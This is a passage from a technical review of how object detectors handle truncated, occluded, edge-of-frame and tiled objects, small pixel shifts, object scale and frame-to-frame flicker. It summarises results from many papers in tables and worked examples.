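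KITTI's difficulty levels allow different amounts of truncation, but they also differ in object size and occlusion, so a detector's lower score at a harder level can't be attributed to truncation alone. PASCAL VOC's "truncated" flag doesn't record how much of the object is missing.

*What is Holding Back Convnets for Detection?* (Pepik, Benenson and colleagues, 2015) used the three-dimensional models in PASCAL 3D+ to calculate what percentage of each object was missing and which side the frame had cut. It tested R-CNN, the forerunner of Faster R-CNN, with three networks, and all three struggled with truncation and occlusion. The best network overall was also the best at every level of truncation, but it had the same weak points as the others. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), which introduced R-CNN, had similarly reported that further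 training on the detection task improved results on both the easiest and the hardest groups of objects but did not shrink the gap between them.

Detectors do worse on truncated objects partly because these objects have fewer visible pixels. Pepik and colleagues warn that detectors do worse on small objects in general.

Hsieh and colleagues report more recent figures from TAO-Amodal, their collection of videos with full-extent boxes. The table gives AP50 for four models they trained further on these boxes. ViTDet-H is a detector with a large transformer backbone, and the other three are trackers, which detect objects and follow them through a video.

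| Model | Under 10% visible | 10–80% visible | Over 80% visible | Partly outside the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet-H | 1.1 | 15.8 | 40.1 | 17.0 |
| GTR | 0.8 | 14.6 | 38.2 | 15.3 |
| QDTrack | 0.4 | 8.0 | 21.8 | 8.1 |
| TET | 0.2 | 5.8 | 15.0 | 4.9 |

The four models differ greatly in accuracy, but each one's score on partly visible objects was 37% to 39% of its score on nearly whole ones. The labels cover each object's full extent, including the part that isn't visible, so a box that fits only the visible part is often counted as wrong. The drop would probably be smaller with COCO's labels, which cover only the visible part.

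*TDBench* (2025) runs a cleaner test, changing only the visible share of the object and keeping its scale fixed. It uses pictures taken from above and moves a square window of constant size until the window contains a set percentage of the object. It tested four vision-language models, not detectors. Their accuracy stayed at 90% or more down to a threshold and then fell quickly. The threshold was 70% of the object visible when the window had 100 times the area of the object's box, and 60% with the other two window sizes.

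Detectors may have a different threshold, or none. A search in December 2026 found no equivalent test of current detectors. *RF-DETR Object Detection vs YOLOv12* (2025) comes closest. It describes a few chosen orchard pictures in which RF-DETR found partly hidden green apples that YOLOv12 missed, but these don't show how often either model detects such apples.

### How truncation differs from occlusion

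Researchers have studied occlusion more than truncation, so it matters which findings about occlusion also apply to truncation. *Detection of Partially Visible Objects* (2013) treats the two as one problem. In the detectors of that time, each region of an object contributed to its score. A region contributed nothing if the image frame cut it off or another object hid it, and when enough regions were missing, the detector failed to detect the object.

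Some later results also suggest that truncation and occlusion pose a shared problem. In the experiments by Pepik and colleagues, specialised training helped only when the truncation or occlusion was slight. In the TAO-Amodal results, scores were about as low for objects partly outside the frame as for partly visible objects in general, although the two groups overlap. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that accuracy on bicycles and chairs, which are often partly hidden in training pictures, varies less under occlusion. Accuracy may likewise vary less under truncation for classes that photographers often cut off.

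Unlike the edge of a frame, an occluding object has features of its own, so a detector can mistake it for the target. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested three models that search for a named object, using cluttered scenes like those a robot arm faces. Under heavy occlusion, almost none of their confident detections landed on the target. Grounding DINO's confidence did not correlate with how much of the target was visible. The correlations for OWLv2 and SAM 3 were 0.45 and 0.25, so a low score from either was at least a weak warning that the target was occluded. This kind of error should be rarer when the target is cut off by the frame, since no object covers it.

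Truncation and occlusion also remove differently shaped parts of an object. The image frame cuts off everything beyond a straight line, such as both of a person's legs, while a lamp post can hide the middle of a person and leave the head and feet visible. A detection rate measured at 50% occlusion therefore doesn't predict the rate at 50% truncation.

Truncation is easier to notice from a detector's output than occlusion. If a box touches the edge of the frame, the object may continue beyond it, and a program that uses the detections can allow for that. An ordinary detector's output has no similar sign that an object is occluded.

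### What the surroundings contribute

Borji cropped objects from COCO's validation images along their bounding boxes and ran the detector on each crop as a separate image. The cropping removed no part of the objects, so this tests the effect of losing the surroundings, not truncation. Two other tests removed the surroundings but left every object at its original size and position.

| Detector | Original pictures, AP | Background removed, all objects kept, AP | One object on white, AP | Object cropped out, AP |
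|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.4 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 8.4 |
| RetinaNet | 40.0 | 39.8 | 33.1 | 16.9 |
| FCOS | 42.8 | 43.6 | 34.5 | 14.3 |
| SSD512 | 29.3 | 30.5 | 27.4 | 13.4 |

Cropping lowered scores by 16 to 29 points, while placing the same object alone on a white background lowered them by only 2 to 8. The loss of surroundings can therefore explain at most about 30% of the drop from cropping.

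Much of the rest probably comes from resizing. Detection software normally scales every picture to a standard size, so a cup 40 pixels wide that fills its crop may reach the network as a blurred shape hundreds of pixels wide. The object also touches all four edges of the crop, which is rare in training photographs. Enlarging the crops beforehand, so that the shorter side measured 300 pixels, lowered the scores further, to 12.1 AP for FCOS and 10.0 for SSD512. Borji attributes the poor results to the detectors' sensitivity to scale and appearance, and found many of the crops very hard to recognise by eye.

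The white-background test gives a better idea of which objects need their surroundings. On large objects, all four detectors did slightly better without them. On small objects, Faster R-CNN's AP fell from 21.5 to 7.5 and that of FCOS from 26.5 to 8.5. When Borji removed the background but kept the other objects, the small-object scores were 17.5 and 22.1, so neighbouring objects seem to help more than the scenery does. (Replacing the background with an unrelated scene is a separate test, because the new scene may suggest a wrong class.)

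Some of the loss on white backgrounds may come from false positives. The single-object test used one picture for each of 36,781 objects, and the detectors drew many boxes on the empty areas. SSD512 returned more than two million boxes in total.

Borji also trained classifiers to name COCO objects from different parts of the picture. A classifier given only the object's surroundings, out to twice the object's size, was right 69.7% of the time. One given only the object was right 86.7% of the time, and adding surroundings raised this to 87.7% at best. The surroundings are often enough to identify the class, but they add little when the object itself is easy to see.

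### Objects near the edge of the frame

Even a fully visible object may be harder to detect near the border. The zone scores from Zheng and colleagues first suggested how widespread the problem might be. All 13 detector versions in their main COCO comparison scored lower in the outermost zone, which covers 36% of the picture, than in the innermost one. The size of the gap varied. DETR and GFocal, a one-stage detector, both had an overall AP of 40.1, but DETR scored 45.7 in the centre and 29.8 at the border, while GFocal scored 43.8 and 31.1.

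The gap was still more than 10 points when the researchers compared only objects of similar size, so object size did not explain it. Truncation may explain part of it, because the zone scores include both whole objects and those cut off by the frame.

In *An Empirical Method to Quantify the Peripheral Performance Degradation in Deep Networks*, Wloka and Tsotsos (2020) isolated the effect of an object's position. They pasted 284 objects into high-resolution scenes, then moved an 800 by 800 pixel window across each scene. Each object stayed whole and kept the same immediate background, and only its distance from the edge of the window changed.

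The detector, Mask R-CNN, had the largest drop in detection rate on the smallest objects. For objects 40 pixels long, the rate was about 10 to 15 percentage points lower up to 75 pixels from the edge, and the loss was greatest at the edge itself. A band 75 pixels wide takes up about a third of the window. Along the edge, the loss was 7 to 10 points for 64-pixel objects and 2 to 3 points for 96-pixel objects. Objects 144 pixels long lost less than 2 points even in the corners. The accuracy of the outlines, measured by IoU, changed little with position.

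These results help explain why Zheng and colleagues found no advantage for the middle cell when they pasted objects into a three-by-three grid. Each cell was 200 pixels wide, and if the objects filled most of their cells, they were too large for the edge to matter much.

### How padding creates blind spots

One cause of edge effects is padding, the extra cells that a convolutional network adds around its feature grids. A filter that averages each cell with its eight neighbours shows how the effect spreads, for example when applied to a plain grey picture in which every cell has the value 9.

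1. At the border, the filter reaches beyond the picture. Networks usually fill the missing cells with zeros, because otherwise the grid would shrink at every layer.
2. The zeros alter the result. In the interior the average is still 9, but along an edge only six of the nine cells are real, so the average is 6. In a corner it is 4.
3. The next layer averages these altered values and adds new zeros. Away from the corners, the outermost row falls to 5 and the second row to 8, so the affected band is now two cells wide.
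4. When a layer makes the grid coarser, each cell covers more of the picture. On a grid with one cell every 16 pixels, each further layer of this kind widens the band by another 16 pixels.

A trained network has thousands of learned filters instead of one average, and the border pattern can strengthen some responses and weaken others.

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) traced a real failure to this process. An SSD-type detector found a small traffic light with a high score in one frame of a road video and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly. The researchers gave the network a picture made entirely of zeros, so that any pattern in the feature grids had to come from the network. Lines appeared along the borders and spread inwards from layer to layer. In a band near the top of the picture, these lines raised the score for "background" and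 lowered the score for "traffic light". A clearly visible light inside the band scored only 7%, and shifting the picture up or down restored a high score.

Uneven padding makes the problem worse. Suppose a row of eight cells has one zero added at each end. A filter three cells wide that moves two cells at a time covers the left zero and cells 1 and 2, then cells 2 to 4, 4 to 6 and 6 to 8, so it never reaches the right zero. With nine cells, it would reach both zeros. In a network with five such layers, the padding is even only if the picture's width and height are each one more than a multiple of 32. The common size of 224 pixels is one pixel too small. Retraining classifiers at 225 pixels, with no additional image content, raised the accuracy of all five networks tested by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

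The 640-pixel input common in current YOLO models is a multiple of 32, so their padding is probably uneven too. Uneven padding alone doesn't prove that they have blind spots, which also depend on the learned filters.

Filling the extra cells with a mirror image of the border instead of zeros removed most of the blind band. Retraining the traffic-light detector with mirror padding raised its AP50 from 49.6 to 57.0 and its AP75 from 3.7 to 8.4. However, zero padding can make training and inference up to 50% faster.

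Detectors do worse near the border of COCO pictures, and Zheng and colleagues blame the training data. The training set has fewer objects near the border, and the features of border objects in the test pictures were more like those of border objects in the training pictures than those of central ones. Padding doesn't seem to be the main reason. When they changed the padding in GFocal's head, the difference between centre and border shrank from 12.7 to 10.8 points, but only because the centre score fell more than the border score, which dropped from 31.1 to 30.4.

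### Objects on the seams between tiles

Satellite pictures and scans of circuit boards are often too large for a detector to process at full resolution, so software cuts them into tiles and runs the detector on each. Every seam becomes an image edge, which can cut through objects, hide their surroundings and add padding. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) tested a network that labels every pixel and found that padding with zeros increased the error rate at tile edges by as much as 35%.

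When tiles don't overlap, an object of width w crosses a vertical seam with probability w/T, where T is the tile width. A 64-pixel object on 640-pixel tiles has a 10% chance of crossing a vertical seam and the same chance of crossing a horizontal one, so about 19% of such objects are cut.

If tiles overlap by at least the width of an object, at least one tile will show the whole object. *Enhancing Lightweight Neural Networks for Small Object Detection in IoT Applications* (2023) sets the overlap to 1.5 times the average object size and describes this as enough for every object, but this overlap guarantees a complete view only of objects up to 1.5 times the average size.

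If detection is also weak within a distance m of the edge, the overlap has to be at least w + 2m for every object to lie outside the weak band in some tile. For the 40-pixel objects in Wloka and Tsotsos's test, with a weak band of 75 pixels, the minimum overlap is 190 pixels.

*From Full Boards to Tiny Defects* (Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of overlapping tiles on two sets of circuit-board pictures, using the smallest YOLO12 model and 640-pixel tiles. An overlap of 128 pixels raised recall from 26–63% to 70–100% for defects centred within 16 pixels of a seam, but required about 35% more tiles. The test sets contained only 35 and 70 pictures, so there were probably few defects near seams.

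Larger overlaps require more tiles. *A multi-modal dataset for insect biodiversity with imagery and DNA* (2025) uses a 60% overlap so that an insect cut by one tile appears intact in the next. On a large picture, this takes about six times as many tiles as using no overlap. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) instead adapts the tiles to the expected size of its targets, which are intruding drones. It uses three tiles of 1,080 pixels with 50% overlap where drones are close and look large, and eight tiles of 640 pixels with 30% overlap where they are far away.

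Overlapping tiles can also return different boxes for the same object. Suppose one tile shows a whole ship and its neighbour shows only 41% of it. The IoU of the two boxes is 0.41, so non-maximum suppression with a threshold of 0.5 keeps both, and the fragment becomes a false positive. Dividing the shared area by the area of the smaller box instead of the union would remove the fragment, but could also remove a small ship that lies in front of a large one.

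Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, present SCAHI, a method that reduces the influence of fragments before the program chooses the final boxes. It gives each prediction a weight that falls smoothly to zero at the tile's inner edges, and the weights of overlapping tiles add up to 1. With tiles of 1,024 pixels and 30% overlap, a prediction 31 pixels from an inner edge has a weight of about 2%, and the neighbouring tile's prediction at the same place has 98%. On the DOTA aerial images, replacing only the merging step of SAHI, the standard tiling method, raised AP50 by 2.3 to 4.0 points. The researchers attribute the gain to the edge weights and a finer search grid that separates closely packed objects.

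Tiling is not always the best choice. Part of its reported benefit comes from enlarging objects, and a larger input can do the same without creating seams. The next table gives AP for two current detectors on VisDrone's drone photographs.

| Method | YOLO26, small | YOLO26, medium |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture at 1,280 pixels | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| Standard SAHI | 31.0 | 34.6 |
| Whole picture at 1,280 pixels plus tiles, ordinary merging | 35.0 | 37.9 |
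| Whole picture at 2,048 pixels | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Whole picture at 2,048 pixels plus tiles, SCAHI | 40.7 | 42.9 |

The researchers chose the SCAHI settings in the last row after seeing earlier VisDrone results, but those settings also beat whole-picture detection on a separate test set. On DOTA, where pictures can be several thousand pixels wide, SCAHI with tiles beat the best whole-picture results at 2,048 pixels by 4.3 to 5.6 points of AP50. These scores cover all objects, so they do not measure how many objects on seams the detector recovered.

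### Training on partial objects

To improve detection of cropped objects, Pepik and colleagues trained R-CNN on truncated examples generated from whole objects. This improved results on slightly truncated objects by 1.5 points but didn't help with moderate or severe truncation. Training a separate network for each level of truncation didn't help with these harder cases either. The researchers concluded that the design of the detector had to change.

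Hsieh and colleagues had more success by adding a small network to the GTR tracker and leaving the rest of the tracker unchanged. The network predicts each object's full box from its features and visible box. AP50 rose from 13.2 to 16.3 on partly visible objects, and from 14.2 to 17.4 on objects partly outside the frame. Pasting artificial occluders into the training pictures added less than 0.3 points to either figure. Retraining the whole tracker lowered AP50 on partly visible objects to 10.4. Most of the benefit may therefore come from better estimates of how far objects extend out of view, rather than from finding more objects.

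Training can also give more weight to the border. Zheng and colleagues relaxed the rule for which candidate boxes count as positive examples, so that objects near the edge provided more of them. On PASCAL VOC, GFocal's score in the outermost zone rose from 34.3 to 37.6, while its score in the centre fell by 0.7 points. On COCO, the border score rose by only 0.1.

How cut objects are labelled in training also affects what a detector learns. Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues cut their training pictures into tiles and kept a defect's label only if at least 40% of its box was visible. Smaller pieces stayed in the tiles without a label, which teaches the detector to treat them as background. That is reasonable when a neighbouring tile contains the whole defect. But a single camera has no neighbouring tile, so the same rule could teach its detector to ignore a person at the edge of the view.

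Objects must also appear at the same scale in the tiles as in the training pictures. A detector trained on whole circuit boards had an AP50 of 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when tested on tiles, because the defects looked much larger than in training. When trained on tiles instead, the same model scored 0.72 on one data set and 0.94 on the other.

Borji's classifiers give an idea of how much training on partial objects could achieve. Borji trained and tested a separate classifier for each of several box sizes, using the central part of PASCAL VOC objects. Accuracy was 94.8% with the full box, 87.2% with a box shrunk to 0.6 of its size, 79% at 0.4 and 61.1% at 0.2. Even a small part of an object often contains enough information to identify it. But the centre may be more informative than the part left in the frame, and a classifier, unlike a detector, doesn't have to find the object.

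Current YOLO models are trained on many truncated objects. By default, the Ultralytics software uses mosaic augmentation, which joins parts of four training pictures into one and often cuts objects at the joins. This may help the models handle truncation better than R-CNN did, but none of the experiments described here measured how the effect of mosaic augmentation varies with how much of the object is visible.

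## How sensitive are detectors to small shifts and changes of size?

A shift of one pixel is too small for most people to notice, and it barely changes a detector's average score on a large test set. But it does change the results on individual images, so a detector may find a pedestrian in one position and miss the same pedestrian one pixel away. A change of size lowers the average score more, because detectors are much less accurate on small objects than on large ones.

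### The best and worst one-pixel shifts

In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Marco Manfredi and Yu Wang of TomTom measured how small shifts affect detectors. They placed each of the 5,000 images in COCO's validation set on a black canvas in four positions: the original, one pixel across, one pixel down, and one pixel in both directions. The whole image stayed in view, so the shifts didn't cut off any part of an object or its surroundings.

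With a perfectly equivariant detector, AP would be the same whichever position the tester chose for each picture. Manfredi and Wang looked for the choice of positions that gave the highest AP over the whole set and the choice that gave the lowest, and reported the difference:

ΔAP = AP(best positions) − AP(worst positions)

The best position for a picture depends on the other pictures, because AP is calculated from one ranked list of the predictions for all of them. Suppose that moving a picture adds a correct detection with a confidence of 0.6 and a false one with 0.7. Whether this raises AP depends on where the other pictures' predictions fall in the list. An exact search would therefore have to try every combination of positions. With four positions for each of 5,000 pictures, there are 4^5,000 combinations.

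Manfredi and Wang used a greedy algorithm instead, which settles one picture at a time:

1. Start with every picture in its original position.
2. Take the first picture and compute the AP of the whole set with that picture in each of its four positions, leaving the others where they are.
3. Keep the position that gives the highest AP, and go on to the next picture.
4. After the last picture, take the AP of the resulting set as the best AP.

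To find the worst AP50, the algorithm keeps the lowest value at each step. One pass takes 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 AP50 computations, and further passes changed the gap by less than 1%. The search may miss the most extreme combinations, but the ones it finds are real, so the true gap in AP50 is at least as large as the measured one.

| Detector | AP50, original positions | AP50, worst positions | AP50, best positions | Gap in AP50 | Gap in AP |
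|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 | 3.4 |

In one picture, RetinaNet called the same animal an elephant in one position and a cow in another, at most one pixel away.

CenterNet, a one-stage detector that looks for the centre point of each object, has the largest gap of the three detectors. It was also the only one trained with random crops and other heavy augmentation, so such training does not remove the sensitivity. CenterNet also keeps the local peaks in a map of centre scores instead of using non-maximum suppression, and Manfredi and Wang suspect that this simpler method is worse at keeping the best boxes.

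They also tested RetinaNet with larger shifts on 100 randomly chosen pictures. The gap in AP50 was 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel, 11.5 for up to three, 16.7 for up to seven and 21.5 for up to 15.

### A range, not an average loss

The gap of 21.5 points is between the detector's scores at the best and worst positions the algorithm could find for each picture, using the correct answers to choose them. A real camera's position isn't chosen this way, so the gap does not mean that a user loses 21.5 points when the camera moves by 15 pixels.

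An invented detector shows how large this effect can be. Suppose it misses every object in 2% of positions, at random. Its recall is 98% wherever the pictures are. A tester who knows the labels and has four positions to choose from can find a miss for about 8% of the objects. With 256 positions, the tester can find one for more than 99%. The 15-pixel test offered 256 positions per picture, so much of the growth from 6.2 to 21.5 points probably comes from the larger choice. (Real results in neighbouring positions are not independent, so the effect is weaker than in this example.)

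The measured scores fit this reading. For all three detectors, the AP50 at the original positions is close to the middle of the range. In the 15-pixel test, the best score was 10.9 points above the original and the worst was 10.6 points below it. Manfredi and Wang describe the original score as an average case. They don't report the AP with every image shifted by the same amount in the same direction, which would show the average loss directly.

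The evidence from classifiers is more direct. *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) shifted 50,000 test photographs sideways by 2% of their width. The accuracy of ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16 fell by no more than 0.22 percentage points.

Ordinary shifts should leave the ranking of detectors much the same, because over 5,000 pictures they help about as often as they hurt. Manfredi and Wang point out that the gaps they measured are as large as the differences between competing detectors, and that a one-pixel shift could therefore change which one looks best, but this would take a very unlucky set of shifts.

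A gap between a detector's scores at different shifts is better evidence about a single picture than about a set of pictures, where the differences can average out. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues, 2023) proposes plotting a detector's score at every shift to see where it is unstable. An equivariant detector has a flat plot. A dip in the plot shows where a detector fails, such as when a pedestrian is close to the edge of the frame. Two detectors with the same average score can have very different plots.

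### How one pixel changes the features

When an image shifts, the output of a network's convolutions shifts with it, but the output of the layers that make the grid coarser does not. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) demonstrates this with a row of eight cells: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling, a common coarsening layer, splits the cells into pairs and keeps the larger value from each. The pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the result is 0, 1, 0, 1.

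If the row moves one cell to the left and wraps around, it becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the stripes disappear. Engineers call this aliasing. Sampling fine detail too coarsely turns it into a different pattern, just as car wheels in a film can seem to turn backwards.

The standard remedy is to blur before discarding any values. Zhang's version first takes the larger value in each pair of neighbours, including overlapping pairs, which gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. It then averages each value with its neighbours, weighting the value itself by one half and each neighbour by a quarter. Finally, it keeps every second value.

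| Method | Original row | Row moved by one cell |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Max pooling with blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 |

Blur reduces the largest difference between the two outputs from 1 to 0.25, but the shift still has some effect.

A shift of two cells avoids this problem because the pairs stay together. Each further halving of the grid doubles the required shift, so features with one cell every 32 pixels move exactly with the picture only when the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows this pattern in a classifier, whose accuracy recovers whenever the shift is a multiple of the pooling step and dips in between.

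Aliasing can also occur before the picture reaches the network. Most YOLO software shrinks pictures by bilinear interpolation, which calculates each new pixel from the four nearest old ones and ignores many others if the reduction is large. Niżeniec and colleagues compared this with area interpolation, which averages all the old pixels that a new one covers. On pictures of workshop tools with strong noise, YOLOv8 scored 29% AP with bilinear interpolation and 78% with area interpolation. This was a test of noise, not of shifts, but it shows how much a detector can depend on the resizing method.

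The fixed patches and position codes that make transformers sensitive to rotation also make them sensitive to shifts. Ding (2023) reports in *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* that a shift of a few pixels reduced the accuracy of Twins, a transformer classifier, from 80.57% to 62.40%. This drop probably reflects the worst shift for each picture, since Maheshwari's transformer lost almost nothing on average.

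### How far the remedies go

Manfredi and Wang retrained two detectors with a three-by-three blur in the downsampling layers of their backbones. They report that the gap between the best and worst AP50 narrowed from 6.4 to 4.6 points for Faster R-CNN and from 5.1 to 3.4 for RetinaNet. However, the worst and best AP50 scores they give for RetinaNet are 51.4 and 58.6, which differ by 7.2 points, so at least one of the RetinaNet figures is wrong. RetinaNet's gap in plain AP fell from 2.2 to 1.4, which matches the scores they give. Overall, the blur seems to remove about 30% of the gap. It lowered RetinaNet's ordinary AP from 36.5 to 35.2 and barely changed Faster R-CNN's.

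A test that didn't search for extreme cases gave similar results. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) resized each COCO picture to 800 by 800 pixels, took two random crops of 736 by 736, and ran Mask R-CNN on both. They then checked how many boxes in the area shared by the crops matched a box in the other crop with an IoU above 0.9.

| Version of Mask R-CNN | Boxes that agree | Box AP |
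|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.1% | 40.1 |
| Same blur everywhere | 68.8% | 40.9 |
| Blur adapted to the content | 69.8% | 41.4 |

The adaptive version blurs busy textures more than clean edges. Here blur improved accuracy as well as consistency, unlike in Manfredi and Wang's RetinaNet, but about 30% of the boxes still had no close counterpart. The requirement is strict for small objects, since a box 20 pixels wide fails if it moves little more than one pixel relative to the scene. In *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection* (2022), blur also restored only part of the consistency of a detector for written words.

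Another possible cause is the coarse output grid. CenterNet makes one prediction for every four pixels in each direction, so a shift of one pixel can move an object's centre from one cell to the next. Manfredi and Wang added layers that gave the detector one prediction per pixel, 16 times as many. The gap in AP50 shrank only from 8.1 to 7.6 points, and ordinary AP fell from 34.6 to 33.4.

They also tried to use the variation to improve accuracy. Running each detector on all four positions and merging the boxes raised AP by 0.2 points for RetinaNet, 0.8 for Faster R-CNN and 1.0 for CenterNet, but it takes four times as long.

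One method for classifiers completely removes the effect of some shifts. In Zhang's example, plain pooling keeps either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where the row starts. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes choosing between the two sets based on their content, for example by keeping the one with the larger values. The network then keeps the same set before and after the shift, and its answer stays the same in 100% of cases. But this guarantee covers only wrap-around shifts, which a real camera does not produce.

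### What newer models do

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested modern classifiers on realistic shifts. They moved a 224-by-224-pixel crop across a slightly larger picture, so that one column of pixels left the view and a new one entered. They measured how often the prediction stays the same after a random one-pixel shift, and how often it stays the same after every one-pixel shift.

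| Model | Same class after a random shift | Same class after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9% | 94.4% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% |

The newer models are steadier than ResNet-50, but some one-pixel shift still changes the class DINOv2 predicts for about one picture in 15. Its features are less stable than its predictions. When Shifman and Weiss used the features to find the most similar of 1,300 other pictures of the same class, some one-pixel shift changed the result for 38% of pictures. The figure was about 10% for a network built to ignore wrap-around shifts.

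This matters for detection because Robinson and colleagues built RF-DETR on a DINOv2 backbone. The features its detection head receives may therefore be unstable too, though further training may have changed this, and the head may tolerate small differences. Searches in December 2026 found no one-pixel shift test of RF-DETR, YOLO26 or any other detector from 2025 or 2026. In the nearest available evidence, *ContextShift* reports that current detectors lose little accuracy when single objects move within a scene.

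Shifman and Weiss propose using a fixed rule to choose one crop of the picture, so that the network usually receives exactly the same pixels before and after a shift. With DINOv2, the predicted class then changed for fewer than 2% of pictures under the worst one-pixel shift, and accuracy fell by less than two points. A detector has to search the whole picture, so it can't discard everything outside one crop. Changing the network itself may suit detectors better. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a transformer that was more robust than several ordinary ones to realistic shifts of up to six pixels and to shifts by fractions of a pixel, but this test also used classifiers.

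### Object size and input resolution

Changes of size lower average accuracy much more than small shifts do. When Maheshwari shrank the test photographs to half their width and height, the accuracy of the same three classifiers fell by 14 to 18 percentage points.

Detectors are still much less accurate on small objects than on large ones. The largest RF-DETR scores 76.2 AP on COCO's large objects, 64.9 on medium ones and 43.2 on small ones, which cover less than 32 by 32 pixels. For the smallest YOLO11, Robinson and colleagues measured 55.6 AP on large objects and 17.3 on small ones. Size does not explain the whole difference, because small objects in photographs are often far away or partly hidden. But *ContextShift* found that shrinking an object within the same scene also lowers accuracy, and does so more than moving it.

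A small object covers fewer pixels, so the detector has less information about it. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026) cites an experiment in which Shermeyer and Van Etten reduced the resolution of satellite pictures from 30 centimetres per pixel to 4.8 metres per pixel, and AP fell from 0.53 to 0.11. With that change, the length of a 4.8-metre car drops from 16 pixels to one.

The same error in pixels also lowers IoU more for a small box than for a large one. *ApneaEye* (2026), which describes a system that monitors breathing with a thermal camera, gives the example of a box of 9 by 6 pixels. If the prediction is one pixel off sideways, the IoU is 0.80. If it is one pixel off both sideways and vertically, the IoU is 0.59, below the threshold for AP75. If it is two pixels off in both directions, the IoU is 0.35, below even the threshold for AP50. For a box ten times as wide and tall, an error of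 one pixel in both directions leaves an IoU of 0.95.

Resizing an image before detection can shrink the objects in it. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a study of drone detection, shows that resizing video frames to 640 by 640 pixels moves many drones into smaller size classes. For example, a drone 30 pixels wide in a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to a width of 10 pixels.

Detectors lose accuracy on small objects first when input resolution drops. When Robinson and colleagues reduced the input of a medium-sized RF-DETR from 640 to 576 pixels, AP fell by 1.1 points on small objects and by 0.1 on large ones. *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) compared six input sizes, from 512 by 416 to 1,600 by 1,280 pixels. The smallest masses gained most from higher resolution, 7.4 points of AP50, but were still the hardest to detect at every input size. On one mammogram with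 two small masses side by side, one of nine models found both at the lowest resolution and seven did at the highest.

The overall score can hide gains on small objects. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), raising the input from 640 to 960 pixels improved AP on small objects by a little over one point. This gain was statistically significant over five training runs, but overall AP did not change significantly.

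Higher resolution can also make large objects harder to detect, because they then cover more cells than the network usually processes. *Visual Accommodation* (2024) compares two versions of DN-DETR, a transformer detector. The version with larger input pictures scored higher on small objects (28.8 AP, compared with 23.9) but lower on large ones (61.8, compared with 63.3), and needed two and a half times the computation. Choosing a suitable scale for each picture improved both scores over the smaller-input version, to 25.6 AP on small objects and 64.6 on large ones, with slightly less computation.

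*Any-scale Object Detection using Arbitrary-scaled Images* (2026) rescales parts of the picture so that every object reaches the detector at about the same height. It enlarges parts with a network that fills in plausible detail. DETR's AP on small objects rose from 11.6 to 19.0, while its AP on large ones stayed at about 47. The remaining gap between small and large objects suggests that enlargement cannot replace detail the camera never recorded.

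### Flicker between video frames

Objects in a video constantly shift and change size by small amounts. A detector that treats each frame separately may detect the same pedestrian with confidence scores of 0.55, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.48 in four successive frames. With a threshold of 0.5, the box appears, disappears, returns and disappears again, which is called flicker.

In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) measured how much detections differ between frames that look the same. They took one frame from each of 1,109 videos, and up to ten frames before and ten after, all within about 0.3 seconds of the chosen frame. Human reviewers removed every neighbour that looked different from the chosen frame. The researchers then replaced each chosen frame with the neighbour on which the detector did worst.

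| Detector | AP, chosen frames | AP, worst neighbours | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 63.1 | 50.6 | 12.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 62.8 | 48.8 | 14.0 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 79.4 | 63.7 | 15.7 |

R-FCN, another two-stage detector, was tested on a different set of videos. As in the one-pixel test, the researchers used the labels to select frames, so these drops measure how unstable the detectors are rather than how much accuracy they lose in a typical frame. Slight blur and video compression may contribute to the drops, along with movement. When the researchers ignored class names and scored only the boxes, the drops were still 10.6 to 12.4 points. The detectors therefore misplaced or missed objects as well as misnaming them. In one case of misnaming, an animal labelled as a fox was labelled as a sheep a few frames later.

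Ordinary AP does not reveal flicker because it ignores the order of the frames. According to *Rethinking Temporal Object Detection from Robotic Perspectives* (2019), Zhang and Wang found that stability correlates only weakly with AP. Their metric, from *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016), counts interruptions in an object's track and measures how much its box jitters. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) notes that most YOLO benchmarks still use single images.

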